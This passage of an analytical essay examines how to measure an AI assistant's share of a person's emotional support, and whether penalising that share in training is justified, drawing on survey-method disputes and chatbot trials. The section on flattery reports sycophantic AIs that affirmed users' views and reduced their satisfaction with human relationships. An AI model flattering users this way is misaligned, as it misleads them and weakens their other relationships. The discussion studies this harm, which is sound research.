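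The cause of the problem is less clear. In 2004 the question came near the end of a long interview, right after questions about clubs and other organizations. Members could be asked for an organization's address, telephone number and the name of a leader. They may have learned that each answer brought more questions, and said "no one" to avoid them. This can't be the whole explanation, because people who belonged to no organizations never faced those follow-ups, and the proportion of them who named nobody still rose from 8.3 percent in 1987 to 33.8 percent in 2004. Lee and Bearman report that later work by Brashears found that question order affected how many names people gave, but not whether they gave any.

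Fischer therefore tried a cruder hypothesis, that a technical fault had turned answers into zeros at random. In the 1985 answers, he moved 20 percent of the people in every category to "no names". This left 27.1 percent with no confidants, compared with the 25.0 percent recorded in 2004 before weighting. The simulation shows that such a fault could have produced most of the result without any change in people's networks. It is not evidence that the fault occurred, and nobody had found one when he wrote.

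Interviewers may also be to blame. Each name a respondent gives lengthens the interview, and interviewers want to finish too. *Interviewer Effects on a Network-Size Filter Question (2016)* covers another survey, in which interviewers could skip up to 15 follow-up questions by recording a small network. Marsden had examined the problem before the dispute began, in *Interviewer Effects in Measuring Network Size Using a Single Name Generator* (2001), and he later put interviewer effects on the "important matters" question at 15 percent despite extensive training. Anthony Paik and Kenneth Sanchagrin then looked for these effects in the disputed data. They report in the abstract of their 2013 article, reprinted in Lewis's *Buddy system* (2013), that network size in the 2004 and 2010 surveys depended significantly on who did the interviewing. Some interviewers in 2004 had recorded highly improbable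 numbers of isolated people. They concluded that the apparent shrinking of networks was an artifact.

Lee and Bearman agree that some interviewers recorded too many people as isolated but doubt that this had much effect on the result. They note that the 2004 survey, unlike earlier rounds, took place in the autumn of a presidential election year, and that the number of names people gave dropped sharply around the first televised debate. They argue that people who were thinking about politics took "important matters" to mean political matters, which they discuss with fewer people.

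McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears (2009), in *Models and marginals*, replied to Fischer that any plausible model of the data still shows a downward trend. They accepted that both surveys probably overcounted people who named nobody, and that the 2004 survey did so more than the 1985 one. *Transformation of social relationships in COVID-19 America* tracks the measure up to 2022 and finds that it never returned to its 1985 level, although people's ideas of what is important may also have changed. A modest decline in the number of confidants is therefore still possible, but it is very hard to believe that the number of people with nobody to talk to nearly tripled, given how few people said they had nobody when interviewers asked in other ways.

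All of these errors would affect the denominator of a support share. Suppose a survey had counted an assistant as one extra confidant for everybody in both years. On the average figures, the assistant would have been 1 of 3.94 confidants in 1985, or 25 percent, and 1 of 3.08 in 2004, or 32 percent. A badly placed question or a tired interviewer would be enough to make its share appear to grow. The error could be much larger for individuals. If a fault like the one Fischer simulated removed all of Ana's human support from the data, the assistant's measured share of her support would jump from 20 to 100 percent. With the weight of 5 used earlier, the penalty would rise from 1 point to 5.

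### Forgotten names and repeated answers

Even careful interviews depend on the respondent's memory. Research reviewed by McPherson and colleagues suggests that people remember their usual patterns of contact well but are poor at reporting exactly whom they dealt with in a given period. They tend to name close contacts first and most reliably, and they name sources of emotional support more reliably than sources of practical help. Alexandra Marin compared answers to the "important matters" question with a fuller list obtained through extensive prompting. The people most likely to appear in the short answer were close to the respondent and connected to others on the list, since one name brings another to mind. Ana would be most likely to leave out a friend like an old schoolmate whom nobody else in her life has met.

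Even people close to a respondent may go unnamed, however. In all three General Social Surveys that Fischer compared, roughly a quarter of the married people who named at least one confidant did not name their spouse. Some may have taken the spouse for granted, or may really discuss important matters with other people. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation. The Korean practice of listing the spouse separately avoids having to guess.

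Asking several questions also helps. Fischer's earlier work used about ten name-generating questions, and tests showed that the whole set described people's networks reliably, while any single question had a high error rate. But more questions make the interview longer and more tiring, and fatigue may have spoiled the 2004 data.

Omissions distort the estimate most when a person has few supporters. If Ana forgets 2 of her 20 conversations with people, the assistant's estimated share of her support rises from 20 to 22 percent. If Ben forgets his only 2 conversations with people, both with his brother, the assistant's estimated share rises from 80 to 100 percent. The estimate is therefore least stable for the people for whom the penalty matters most.

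A good measure should also give similar results when repeated, unless the person's life has changed. There is little evidence on whether existing measures do. Jones and colleagues found no significant change in average network size over the first 18 months of the Vancouver study, but an average can stay the same even if individuals name different people each time. In 2006, McPherson asked 839 of the 1,467 people from the 2004 survey the "important matters" question again. According to Fischer, their new answers resembled those from 1985 more than their own answers from 2004. McPherson noted that the 2006 interviews were by telephone, came after publicity about the original finding, and missed everyone who had dropped out.

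In the Dutch cohort, individual answers changed far more than the averages did. Between 2019 and 2020, 46 percent of participants went down by at least two people in the number they named, 28 percent went up by at least two, and 26 percent stayed within one. The average drop was seven people and the average rise was six. The pandemic must account for some of this. But Steijvers and colleagues did not record whether participants named the same people in both years, so they could not tell who had come or gone, or how many of the missing friends were still around but didn't come to mind that day.

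## How can an assistant be counted alongside people?

Ben's 80 percent comes from counting conversations, 8 with the assistant and 2 with his brother. Counting supporters, or weighting them by how close he feels to them, gives a very different figure for the same month. The counting method determines which changes in Ben's life would earn the assistant a better score in training.

### Four versions of the share

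Most name generators count people, and a share can do the same. Let *a* be the number of assistants that gave someone emotional support during the month, and *h* the number of people who did. Then

*S* (by supporters) = *a* / (*a* + *h*)

Ben has one assistant and one brother, so the assistant's share is 50 percent. A penalty on this version would reward the assistant for getting him to confide in someone new, since a single conversation with a colleague would lower the share to 33 percent. Extra calls to his brother would not be rewarded. The share would stay at 50 percent whether Ben had 8 conversations a month with the assistant or 80.

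The version used so far counts supportive episodes:

*S* (by episodes) = *A* / (*A* + *H*)

A penalty on this version would reward the assistant when Ben talks to people more or to the assistant less. Its weakness is that every episode counts the same, regardless of length. If Ben has eight ten-minute chats with the assistant and two hour-long calls with his brother, the assistant's share is 80 percent of the episodes but only 40 percent of the time. Time is a doubtful measure of comfort too, since a long conversation can be tedious.

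Weighting supporters by closeness is an attempt to allow for such differences. On Kahn and Antonucci's diagram of three circles, a researcher could give each supporter in the inner circle a weight of 3, each one in the middle circle 2, and each one in the outer circle 1. If *w* is the assistant's weight and *W* is the total weight of the people who gave support, then

*S* (by closeness) = *w* / (*w* + *W*)

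Ben puts his brother in the inner circle and the assistant in the outer one, so the assistant's share is 1/(1 + 3), or 25 percent. However, the circles only rank supporters. The method doesn't imply that someone in the inner circle is worth three times as much as someone in the outer one, and with weights of 9, 3 and 1 the share would be 10 percent.

A penalty on this version would reward the assistant for staying in the outer circle, but Ben could go to it for comfort every night without raising its share. Multiplying each episode by the supporter's weight would solve this problem and give a share of (8 × 1) / (8 × 1 + 2 × 3), or 57 percent, though the result would still depend on invented weights.

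Ben could supply the weights himself. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, uses a closeness scale on which participants pick the image that best describes their relationship with a chatbot. Participants also say how comfortable they would be consulting an acquaintance, an expert, a friend and an AI chatbot about personal issues. If Ben rated the assistant and his brother on the same scale, the developer would at least not have to guess how close he feels to each.

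The remaining version asks whom a person would turn to next. A researcher describes *K* situations, such as a quarrel or a sleepless night, and scores 1 each time the person chooses the assistant, 0 for a human and a half for both. If *c* is the total score, then

*S* (by preference) = *c* / *K*

This number depends on whom Ben says he would turn to, not on his past conversations. He might say his brother every time and still open the assistant at midnight because his brother is asleep. A penalty would reward the assistant for changing what Ben says he would do, whether or not he does it.

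In their four-week experiment with ChatGPT, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked 981 participants whom they would choose for venting or talking about personal issues. The options were a chatbot, a human online, a human in person and no preference, and participants could tick more than one. Over the four weeks, the proportion who ticked the chatbot rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, while the proportion who ticked either human option fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent. If the two human options count as one choice, the chatbot's share of all choices rose from 24 to 29 percent.

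The answers depend heavily on who the "human" is. In the same team's three other studies, between 63 and 76 percent of participants chose an AI over a stranger taking part in the same study. Shi and colleagues suggest that people in the four-week experiment may have taken "human" to include friends, relatives or a therapist. A question for Ben would therefore have to name his brother instead of referring to "a human".

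Preferences can also shift quickly. After a five-minute chat with an AI about an emotional experience, 70.1 percent of participants said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had chatted with a person. Some questionnaires don't have users choose between an AI and a person. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) has users rate whether a chatbot is "usually one of the first resources I turn to". Ana and Ben could both agree with that without saying who their other resources are.

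The table shows how four changes would affect the three versions that can be calculated from Ben's month, assuming he puts the new colleague in the outer circle.

| Change in Ben's month | By supporters | By episodes | By closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% | 25% |
| Two more talks with his brother | 50% | 67% | 25% |
| One talk with a new colleague | 33% | 73% | 20% |
| Four talks with the assistant instead of eight | 50% | 67% | 25% |
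| The assistant moves to his inner circle | 50% | 80% | 50% |

Counting episodes seems the best basis for a penalty, because it is the only measure that changes when Ben talks more with his brother or less with the assistant. The count doesn't show that he has come to see the assistant as one of his closest confidants, so a developer should ask about closeness separately.

### Chatbots on scales written for people

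Some researchers have already put chatbots into questionnaires designed for friends and relatives. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI and found lower well-being among those who used chatbots mainly for companionship. To measure human support, it adapted the Lubben scale's questions about how many relatives and how many friends a person can talk to about private matters.

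The supplement to the published version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, contains a nearly identical question about chatbots. The answers use the Lubben scale's bands but are numbered from 1, so a 3 means two chatbots. The average score for chatbots participants could confide in was 2.89, close to the average of about 2.87 per question for relatives and friends (5.73 in total across the two questions).

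A researcher could use these answers to estimate what share of each person's supporters are chatbots. Someone with two chatbots, one relative and "three or four" friends would have a share of about 2/6.5, or 31 percent. Zhang and colleagues instead combined the chatbot question with six others, on topics such as daily time and pride in using chatbots, into a score for intensity of use. We can also infer little from the average about ordinary users of assistants, because participants had to have used Character.AI for over a month and talked with at least three of its chatbots.

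A newer instrument, the AI-Support Scale, measures how much support people feel they get from AI. Wang-Sun and colleagues adapted its questions from a scale for support received online, because older scales were designed for support from people one knew offline. They tested 31 questions in China in July and August 2025. Factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which questions people tend to answer alike, sorted the questions into four groups: emotional support and esteem, companionship, information, and practical help. The researchers dropped five questions that fitted poorly, leaving eight in the first group and six in each of the others.

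They then used an algorithm to sort the 1,090 respondents into five groups of people with similar scores. In the table, 0 is the average for the whole sample and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The last column comes from a separate questionnaire about support in the respondents' offline lives.

| Group | People | Emotional support from AI | Companionship from AI | Information from AI | Practical help from AI | Support received offline |
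|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emo-Companion | 378 | 1.02 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 1.76 |
| Moderate-Low | 235 | 0.02 | −0.31 | −0.65 | −0.75 | 2.37 |
| Resource-Oriented | 174 | −0.51 | 0.45 | 1.21 | 0.99 | 3.22 |
| Minimal Support | 154 | −1.36 | −1.37 | −1.66 | −1.50 | 3.58 |
| Utilitarian | 149 | −0.62 | −0.95 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 2.73 |

A penalty on hours would wrongly apply to the Resource-Oriented group, who get more information and practical help from AI than any other group but less emotional support than average.

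The last column shows that the people who get the most emotional support from AI report the least support offline. Wang-Sun and colleagues say this only indicates a possible relationship. They say they ran no correlation analysis because the number of groups was unstable. That reason is puzzling, since they could have correlated each person's AI score with their offline score without using the groups. They also acknowledge that choosing five groups was partly a matter of judgement and that the results may not hold outside China. More than two thirds of the respondents were under 35.

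The scale doesn't yield a support share either. A score of 1.02 means that someone gets more emotional support from AI than most of the sample, but it isn't an amount that a researcher could add to the support they get from people. Dividing the AI score by the sum of both columns would give the Utilitarian group a negative share.

Asking the same questions about both sources would be better. Shi and colleagues did this by having people rate 14 statements from 1 to 7 for an AI and for a human stranger, including statements about whether they would feel heard or understood. Like the MSPSS, though, such ratings can't show how much of someone's support comes from each source.

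### Comfort inside other tasks

Counting episodes requires a definition of an episode. In their paper on regulation, Shi and colleagues describe people who let slip guilt about a quarrel while drafting an apology, or anxiety about their health while preparing questions for a doctor. The assistant may comfort them in a sentence or two and then return to the task.

Say Ana has ten such exchanges a month on top of her five supportive conversations with the assistant. If each one counts as an episode, the assistant's share of her support is 15/35, or 43 percent. If none counts, it is 5/25, or 20 percent. If each counts as a tenth of an episode, it is 6/26, or 23 percent. So the rule for counting passing remarks could more than double the assistant's share without any change in what Ana does.

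There is a good argument for counting small exchanges, because people can be comforted without seeking comfort, and these exchanges may be how the habit begins. The argument against is that counting them would make the comparison with people unfair. Ana's colleagues presumably also say "that sounds awful" while helping her with a spreadsheet. When surveyed about who supported her, she will remember only the conversations that mattered, whereas the developer's logs record every kind word from the assistant. A fairer rule would count only exchanges in which the user's feelings became the main subject for a while, and apply the same test to conversations with people.

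Existing methods of classifying conversations give some idea of how hard this would be. In the four-week experiment, one language model summarised each conversation in a sentence and another assigned the summary to a topic. Emotional support was the topic of 43.1 percent of conversations among people told to discuss personal matters, and 9.6 percent among those free to talk about anything. If the assistant offered sympathy during a chat about an email, a one-sentence summary could easily leave it out. Shi and colleagues also measured the proportion of messages containing behaviour such as validating the user's feelings. This measure would pick up brief comfort but produce far higher counts.

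Asking users to classify their own use isn't enough to establish whether they rely on a chatbot for emotional support. Only 11.8 percent of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' survey gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0 percent used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe their relationship with the chatbot. Among the chat sessions that 237 of them donated, 80.3 percent involved seeking emotional or social support. The participants chose to share these sessions, which took place on a service built around invented characters. One of the supplement's examples of emotional support describes a user who wants help to carry on their "legacy" in "an ongoing conflict", which reads like comfort for a character in a story. A developer would have to decide whether to count that as comfort for the user as well.

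### Rehearsals and rival chatbots

An assistant can also help someone get support from people. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions and found that people use language models to rehearse difficult conversations. For example, Ben might practise telling his brother he is lonely, and then ring him.

If the rehearsal counts as support, Ben has 9 episodes with the assistant and 3 with his brother, and the assistant's share falls from 80 to 75 percent. If he needs three rehearsals before he makes the call, the share falls only to 79 percent. A penalty would then barely reward the assistant for one of the most useful things it could do. If rehearsals were left out, the share would fall to 73 percent in both cases.

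But leaving rehearsals out is risky too. Ben could rehearse all month, feel better each time and never make the call, and the share would leave out a good deal of comfort he got from the assistant. A reasonable compromise is to treat help with wording as practical help, and to count a rehearsal as emotional support only if much of it is comfort or reassurance. Some rehearsals would still count in the numerator, but a developer could apply the rule without knowing whether Ben made the call.

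When someone uses several chatbots, the products' marketing is a poor guide to which ones provide emotional support. *She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 204 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, a companion app, and interviewed 30. Some used ChatGPT as a confidant and Replika as a writing assistant. Replika also lets one person create several characters, and *From Dyads to Groups* (2026) compares support from a single AI with support from a group of AI agents. If Ben confided in one person and nine characters on the same app, the AI share of his supporters would be 9/10 if each character counted separately, or 1/2 if they counted as one.

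Episodes avoid that difficulty but leave another. Suppose Ben keeps his 8 conversations with the assistant and 2 with his brother, and starts having 10 a month with a rival's companion app. There are three ways to treat the new conversations:

- Leaving them out keeps the assistant's share at 8/10, or 80 percent.
- Adding them to the denominator alone lowers it to 8/20, or 40 percent.
- Adding them to both numerator and denominator gives all AI together 18/20, or 90 percent.

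Adding other chatbots only to the denominator would be a mistake in training, because it would reward the assistant for sending Ben to one of them. The 90 percent figure best describes his situation, but using it would penalize the assistant's developer for another developer's product, which it can't see or control. It therefore makes sense to compare the assistant only with people during training. Researchers who want to know whether AI in general is replacing friends should add all the chatbots together.

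### Support that is not returned

A deeper objection to the share is that comfort from a chatbot and comfort from a person are too different to add. Ben and his brother take turns listening to each other. Each gives up an evening to do it, and both know it. Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both note that chatbots lack true reciprocity. Some users feel the difference. In *Two's a Crowd* (2026), a study of software developers with ADHD who work in the company of people or AI, one participant said that an AI doesn't seem to get bored, and that if it kept them company it would be doing so "just to placate me".

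Manoli and colleagues found that participants could be deeply attached to a chatbot while denying that it had real human qualities. They tended to see chatbots as a complement to human relationships, with their own advantages, such as constant availability. On this view, Ben's 8 conversations and his 2 are too different in kind to add together.

The case for counting assistants alongside people is that people report getting emotional support from AI too. *Generative Confidants* (2026), a diary study, found that 22 participants, most of the sample, described difficult feelings before a conversation with AI and better ones during or after it. One called the AI "much more positive than anyone else in my life". In Shi and colleagues' studies, the statements about emotional support were almost equally consistent with one another when people rated an AI and a human (0.93 and 0.92 on a measure whose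 maximum is 1). This suggests that people understand the statements in much the same way for both, but it doesn't prove that a 6 for an AI means as much as a 6 for a person.

Human support doesn't always go both ways either. A therapist or helpline volunteer may comfort Ben for months without telling him anything about their own life, and network surveys still let people name professionals as supporters. It would be odd to exclude the assistant for lacking reciprocity while including the therapist. A critic could answer that a therapist can at least care about Ben, but that is a different objection, and it can't be settled by asking whether Ben feels comforted.

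Support from AI and support from people have enough in common for the AI's share to be meaningful, but they differ enough for the mix to matter. The penalty depends on both points. Nutritionists do something similar when they calculate what share of someone's calories comes from sugar. Calories from different foods can be added as energy, but their source still matters.

A developer who thinks that a conversation with a person is worth more can say how much more. Let *r* be the number of conversations with the assistant that are worth one with a person. The share becomes

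*S* = *A* / (*A* + *rH*)

With *r* = 1, Ben's share is 80 percent. With *r* = 2 it is 8/12, or 67 percent, and with *r* = 4 it is 50 percent. Ana's share also falls, from 20 percent to 11 and then 6. For any positive *r*, Ben's share stays above Ana's, and either share rises over time only if the ratio of *A* to *H* rises. People who disagree about the worth of a chatbot's comfort can therefore agree on who depends on it more by this measure, and on whether that dependence is changing. They would disagree about the size of the penalty and about whether Ben's share is over a limit such as 50 percent.

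This works only if *r* is the same for everyone, which is doubtful. Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to chat with an AI or a person, regardless of which they had asked for. Those who got the AI rated it more empathic if they had asked for it, although another language model's ratings of its messages showed no difference in empathy. If the same words comfort one person more than another, no single value of *r* will suit both.

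## Is a larger share bad for the user?

A developer has a reason to penalize the assistant's share of someone's emotional support only if a larger share tends to leave that person worse off. That would happen if the assistant's comfort replaced comfort from people, and if comfort from people was worth more. The evidence that chatbots reduce people's contact with one another is thin. Three trials lasting three or four weeks found no significant effect on such contact, although two of them found changes in whom people said they would turn to. The evidence that human company relieves loneliness more than chatbots do is somewhat better.

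### Displacement and compensation

Displacement means that the assistant's support replaces support a person would otherwise have had from people. Compensation means that it fills a gap people were not filling. Either could explain why Ben gets 80 percent of his support from the assistant. He may have confided in his brother ten times a month until he discovered the assistant, or he may never have confided in him more than twice a month.

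Let *H*₀ be the number of supportive conversations Ben would have with people in a month without the assistant, and *δ* the number of these he loses for each conversation with the assistant. Then

*H* = *H*₀ − *δA*

Ben has 8 conversations with the assistant and 2 with his brother, so *H*₀ is 2 + 8*δ*. The table shows what different values of *δ* would imply.

| *δ* | Supportive conversations without the assistant | Supportive conversations now | Assistant's share now |
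|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure compensation) | 2 | 10 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 10 | 80% |
| 1 (full displacement) | 10 | 10 | 80% |

If *δ* is 0, Ben has gained eight comforting conversations a month without losing any with his brother, whereas if it is 1, eight conversations with the assistant have replaced eight with his brother. *δ* could also be negative, if the assistant encouraged him to ring his brother more often than he otherwise would.

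Nobody can observe Ben's *H*₀, because he can't live through the same month both with and without a chatbot, so researchers have to compare groups. If displacement is common, people randomly given a chatbot should confide in others less than similar people without one. If compensation is common, they should confide in others as much as before, and the people with the fewest confidants should benefit most.

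Chatbot use may make people lonely (displacement), or lonely people may turn to chatbots (compensation). A survey that finds lonely people among the heaviest users fits either account. Both could be true of the same person at different times. Ben might turn to the assistant in his first month in a new town because he knows nobody there. A year later, he might still know nobody because talking to the assistant was enough to get him through the evenings.

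### What four weeks with ChatGPT changed

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the main results of the four-week ChatGPT trial mentioned earlier, which OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 981 participants to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked. Participants talked to ChatGPT for about five minutes a day and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it in total.

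Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main questions, which were whether the groups would differ in loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), participants rated their loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, and their emotional dependence and problematic use from 1 to 5.

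Neither the type of voice nor the topic had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. Heavier users had worse outcomes regardless of their group, but they had chosen to use ChatGPT more, perhaps because they were already having a difficult month.

The shift in whom participants said they would turn to about personal issues, described earlier, was not one of the four main outcomes. When Shi and colleagues broke it down by topic, they found it in two of the three groups.

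| Assigned topic | Preference for humans | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Anything | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Non-personal | Negligible change | Negligible change |

These seem to be changes in percentage points. If the groups were similar in size, the average would be a fall of about 5 points for humans and a rise of about 7 for AI, close to the changes in the whole sample.

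The shift in preferences is compatible with the lack of effects on the main outcomes. A woman who has had 28 pleasant chats about her marriage may now be willing to bring the next quarrel to ChatGPT, but she could still see her friends as often as before and feel no lonelier. Preferences may also change before behaviour does. Five minutes a day comes to less than two and a half hours over the four weeks, too little to displace much time with friends.

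Everyone used ChatGPT for the same four weeks, but the preferences of those who kept to non-personal topics barely changed, which makes it less likely that the other participants' preferences would have shifted anyway. Still, Shi and colleagues report standard errors for the shifts but no significance tests, and they acknowledge that stated preferences may not match what people do. Participants told to discuss personal matters with an AI may also have guessed that the researchers wanted to know whether they would come to like it.

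A larger gap in the evidence is that every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show what would have happened to these people without a chatbot. It can show whether personal conversations with an AI do more harm than conversations about, say, history. But if all three kinds of conversation made people slightly lonelier, or slightly less lonely, by the same amount, the groups would look alike at the end and the researchers would find no effect of topic.

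### Trials in which some people had no chatbot

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) had some participants talk to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks, while a control group played word games for as long. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or participants' relationships with family and friends. This is evidence against chatbots quickly displacing human relationships, although an effect could be too small for the study to detect or take longer than three weeks to appear.

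Guingrich and Graziano did find one difference: chatbot users had a stronger desire to connect socially than the word-game players after one week (an average of 1.95 against 1.46) and again after two. If chatting had satisfied people's need for company, it should have weakened that desire. The result could mean that chatting reminds people of what they enjoy about conversation, or that it leaves them wanting something it can't provide.

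Other trials have compared a chatbot's comfort with a person's. At the University of British Columbia (UBC), researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a student they had never met, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted another student were less lonely afterwards. The chatbot reduced loneliness no more than the journal did.

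The UBC result suggests that displacement would harm users if it happened. Students who replaced a daily exchange with a stranger with one with a chatbot would have missed out on a benefit, and a friend presumably offers more than a stranger does. Li, the study's lead author, suspects that people benefit from giving support as well as receiving it, because it makes them feel that they matter. However, the trial compared whole conversations, so it can't isolate the cause. Another possible cause is that a fellow student, unlike a chatbot, might become a real friend and meet in person.

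Chatbots can relieve loneliness for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a week-long experiment in which participants rated their loneliness before and after a daily session with a chatbot. Their average rating fell by about 7.6 points from 36.6 before a session. On four of the seven days, they were significantly less lonely after the session than people in a control group. Loneliness declined gradually in both groups over the week, so the chatbot did not cause all of the improvement.

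These findings are easier to reconcile if talking to a chatbot relieves loneliness briefly but doesn't reduce it in the long run. Ben may feel better at midnight after telling the assistant about his day, but be just as lonely at the end of the month. An assistant could therefore score well on his mood after each conversation and still be a poor replacement for his brother.

### How flattery affects other relationships

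The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues offers the best evidence on how an assistant's manner affects its users' other relationships. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic AI that affirmed their views, a neutral AI, an AI that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI had twelve conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where people might be about to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep, because flattery could do more damage there.

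Participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their AI and from close friends and family. They still preferred friends and family, but on a 7-point scale the gap was 0.37 points smaller for those with the sycophantic AI than for those with the neutral one. The sycophantic group also reported lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70).

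Both differences amount to about a fifth of a standard deviation. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, the average person with a sycophantic AI was about as satisfied as someone at the 42nd percentile of the neutral group. Few people would notice such a change in themselves. It could matter more across hundreds of millions of users, or if it kept growing after the third week. We can't tell from the study whether it did.

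Time spent with other people did not differ between the two groups, so the sycophantic AI seems to have changed how people felt about their conversations with others without making them withdraw. People with the neutral AI felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. Satisfaction dropped most where this difference had shrunk most, and the researchers found no significant direct effect of flattery on satisfaction once they adjusted for this difference.

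A single conversation can start this process. In another of their experiments, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral AI, then imagined raising it with someone they would normally confide in. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make that person understand, and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the situation enough. If Ben feels that way at midnight, he has less reason to call his brother in the morning. The researchers asked only about expectations, so we don't know how many participants went on to have the conversation.

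These results would probably raise a support share based on whom people say they would turn to, because participants came closer to preferring the AI. They would not raise a share based on contact with people, as long as participants kept confiding in others as before. Suppose Ana has her usual 20 supportive conversations with people and 5 with a flattering assistant, but now finds her friends a little slow to take her side. The assistant's share of her support is still 20 percent, and no version of the share would record that she gets less enjoyment from the 20 conversations with people.

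Ibrahim and colleagues measured how much time people spent with others, not how often they confided in them. Ana could keep spending every Saturday with her sister but stop mentioning her panic attacks. She would spend the same hours with people but have fewer supportive conversations with them, so the study doesn't rule out a change in the assistant's share of support when that share is measured by counting episodes.

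The study also provides little evidence on whether people would be better off without an AI. The group without one filled in only the first and last surveys, while the others reported their preferences, social satisfaction and time with people every week. The main comparisons are between a flattering AI and a neutral one. They give developers a good reason to train assistants not to flatter people who confide in them, which developers could do without measuring an assistant's share of anyone's emotional support.

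### What surveys of lonely users can show

Surveys cover longer periods and more ordinary use than these trials, but they don't establish whether chatbot use affects well-being or the reverse. In the survey of Character.AI users that linked companionship with lower well-being, people with smaller social networks were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. The link with lower well-being was stronger among people who used the service intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves, but heavier use in general was associated with higher well-being.

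*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* starts from the social compensation hypothesis, which holds that people with few human contacts turn to chatbots for needs that nobody else is meeting. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, as the hypothesis predicts, but the link was weak. Network size, age, gender, relationship status and length of experience with the service together explained only about 3 percent of the variation in who used chatbots this way. Single people were slightly less likely to do so than others, which the hypothesis does not predict.

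Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* describes the result more strongly, saying that users with limited social networks "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots". The survey asked people about their networks, chatbot use and well-being at one time, so it could not show whether the loneliness came before the chatbot use. The article also suggests that isolated people may be drawn to chatbots and then see even less of others, creating a vicious circle. This is plausible, but a single survey cannot show it.

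Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital ran a far larger survey, of 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, according to Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026). In the typical country, 33 percent had used AI as a companion. The survey ran from May 28 to August 21, 2026. In 14 of the countries, the pollsters did not select participants at random, so the figures may not represent all young people there.

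Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?* reports that young people who used AI as a companion had about 70 percent higher odds of high loneliness than those who didn't, after the researchers adjusted for other factors. The increase in probability is smaller than 70 percent. If 25 in 100 young people without an AI companion were very lonely, 70 percent higher odds would mean about 36 in 100 among those with one.

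*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) quotes the researchers' warning that they can't tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both. For example, moving to a new school could make someone lonely and also leave them with more evenings alone with a phone. The researchers also couldn't say whether AI companions were supplementing or replacing human relationships. About 93 percent of young people had a close friend they saw in person, so most of those with an AI companion must have had one too. AI therefore hadn't completely replaced human relationships for most of them, but they could still have been confiding in their friends less.

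*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected they felt. The first result is what we would expect if chatbots displace human contact, and the second if people use chatbots to compensate for a lack of it. Both could be happening, but a finding that depends on how researchers measure loneliness is a weak basis for choosing a penalty.

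### Spreading support across several people

These studies all treat AI as the concern, but the concern could instead be getting most of one's support from any single source. Cheung, Gardner and Anderson (2015), in *Emotionships*, studied the relationships people use to manage particular emotions. For example, someone might go to one friend when sad and another when anxious. People who turned to different people for different emotions reported higher well-being than people who had about as many close relationships but relied on fewer of them to manage their emotions.

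This is probably the best reason to think that how support is distributed matters, as well as how much there is. A person who depends on one confidant has no one to turn to when that confidant is ill, busy or the cause of the trouble. Different people are good at different things, and the friend who can make Ana laugh may be hopeless with a panic attack. But the link between variety and well-being is a correlation, and well-being may be the cause. Cheerful people may find it easier to keep several friends who are willing to listen.

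The finding doesn't clearly support a penalty on the assistant. If Ana uses it only for panic attacks and goes to her sister and friends about everything else, she has added a specialised source of help to the several she already had. By the reasoning in *Emotionships*, this could be good for her, even though it raises the assistant's share of her support from nothing to 20 percent. Her sister provides 14 of her 25 supportive conversations, or 56 percent, so if concentration itself were the problem, a developer would have more reason to worry about the sister's share.

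By contrast, the same research suggests that the assistant's large share is bad for Ben. He turns to it nearly every time he is sad, anxious or angry, and would have only his brother if it failed him. Another confidant would help him even if the assistant were a person. The research therefore supports helping Ben find other people to talk to, which would also lower the assistant's share, but it doesn't support lowering the share by comforting him less.

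### When nobody better is available

In a variation of Ben's case, he is gay. When he told his brother, the only person he confided in, his brother called it a phase and changed the subject. Ben still calls him twice a month but feels worse each time. The calls no longer give Ben emotional support, so the assistant now provides 100 percent of what he gets. Training the assistant to reduce this share could make it comfort Ben less, or urge him to open up to a brother who hurts him.

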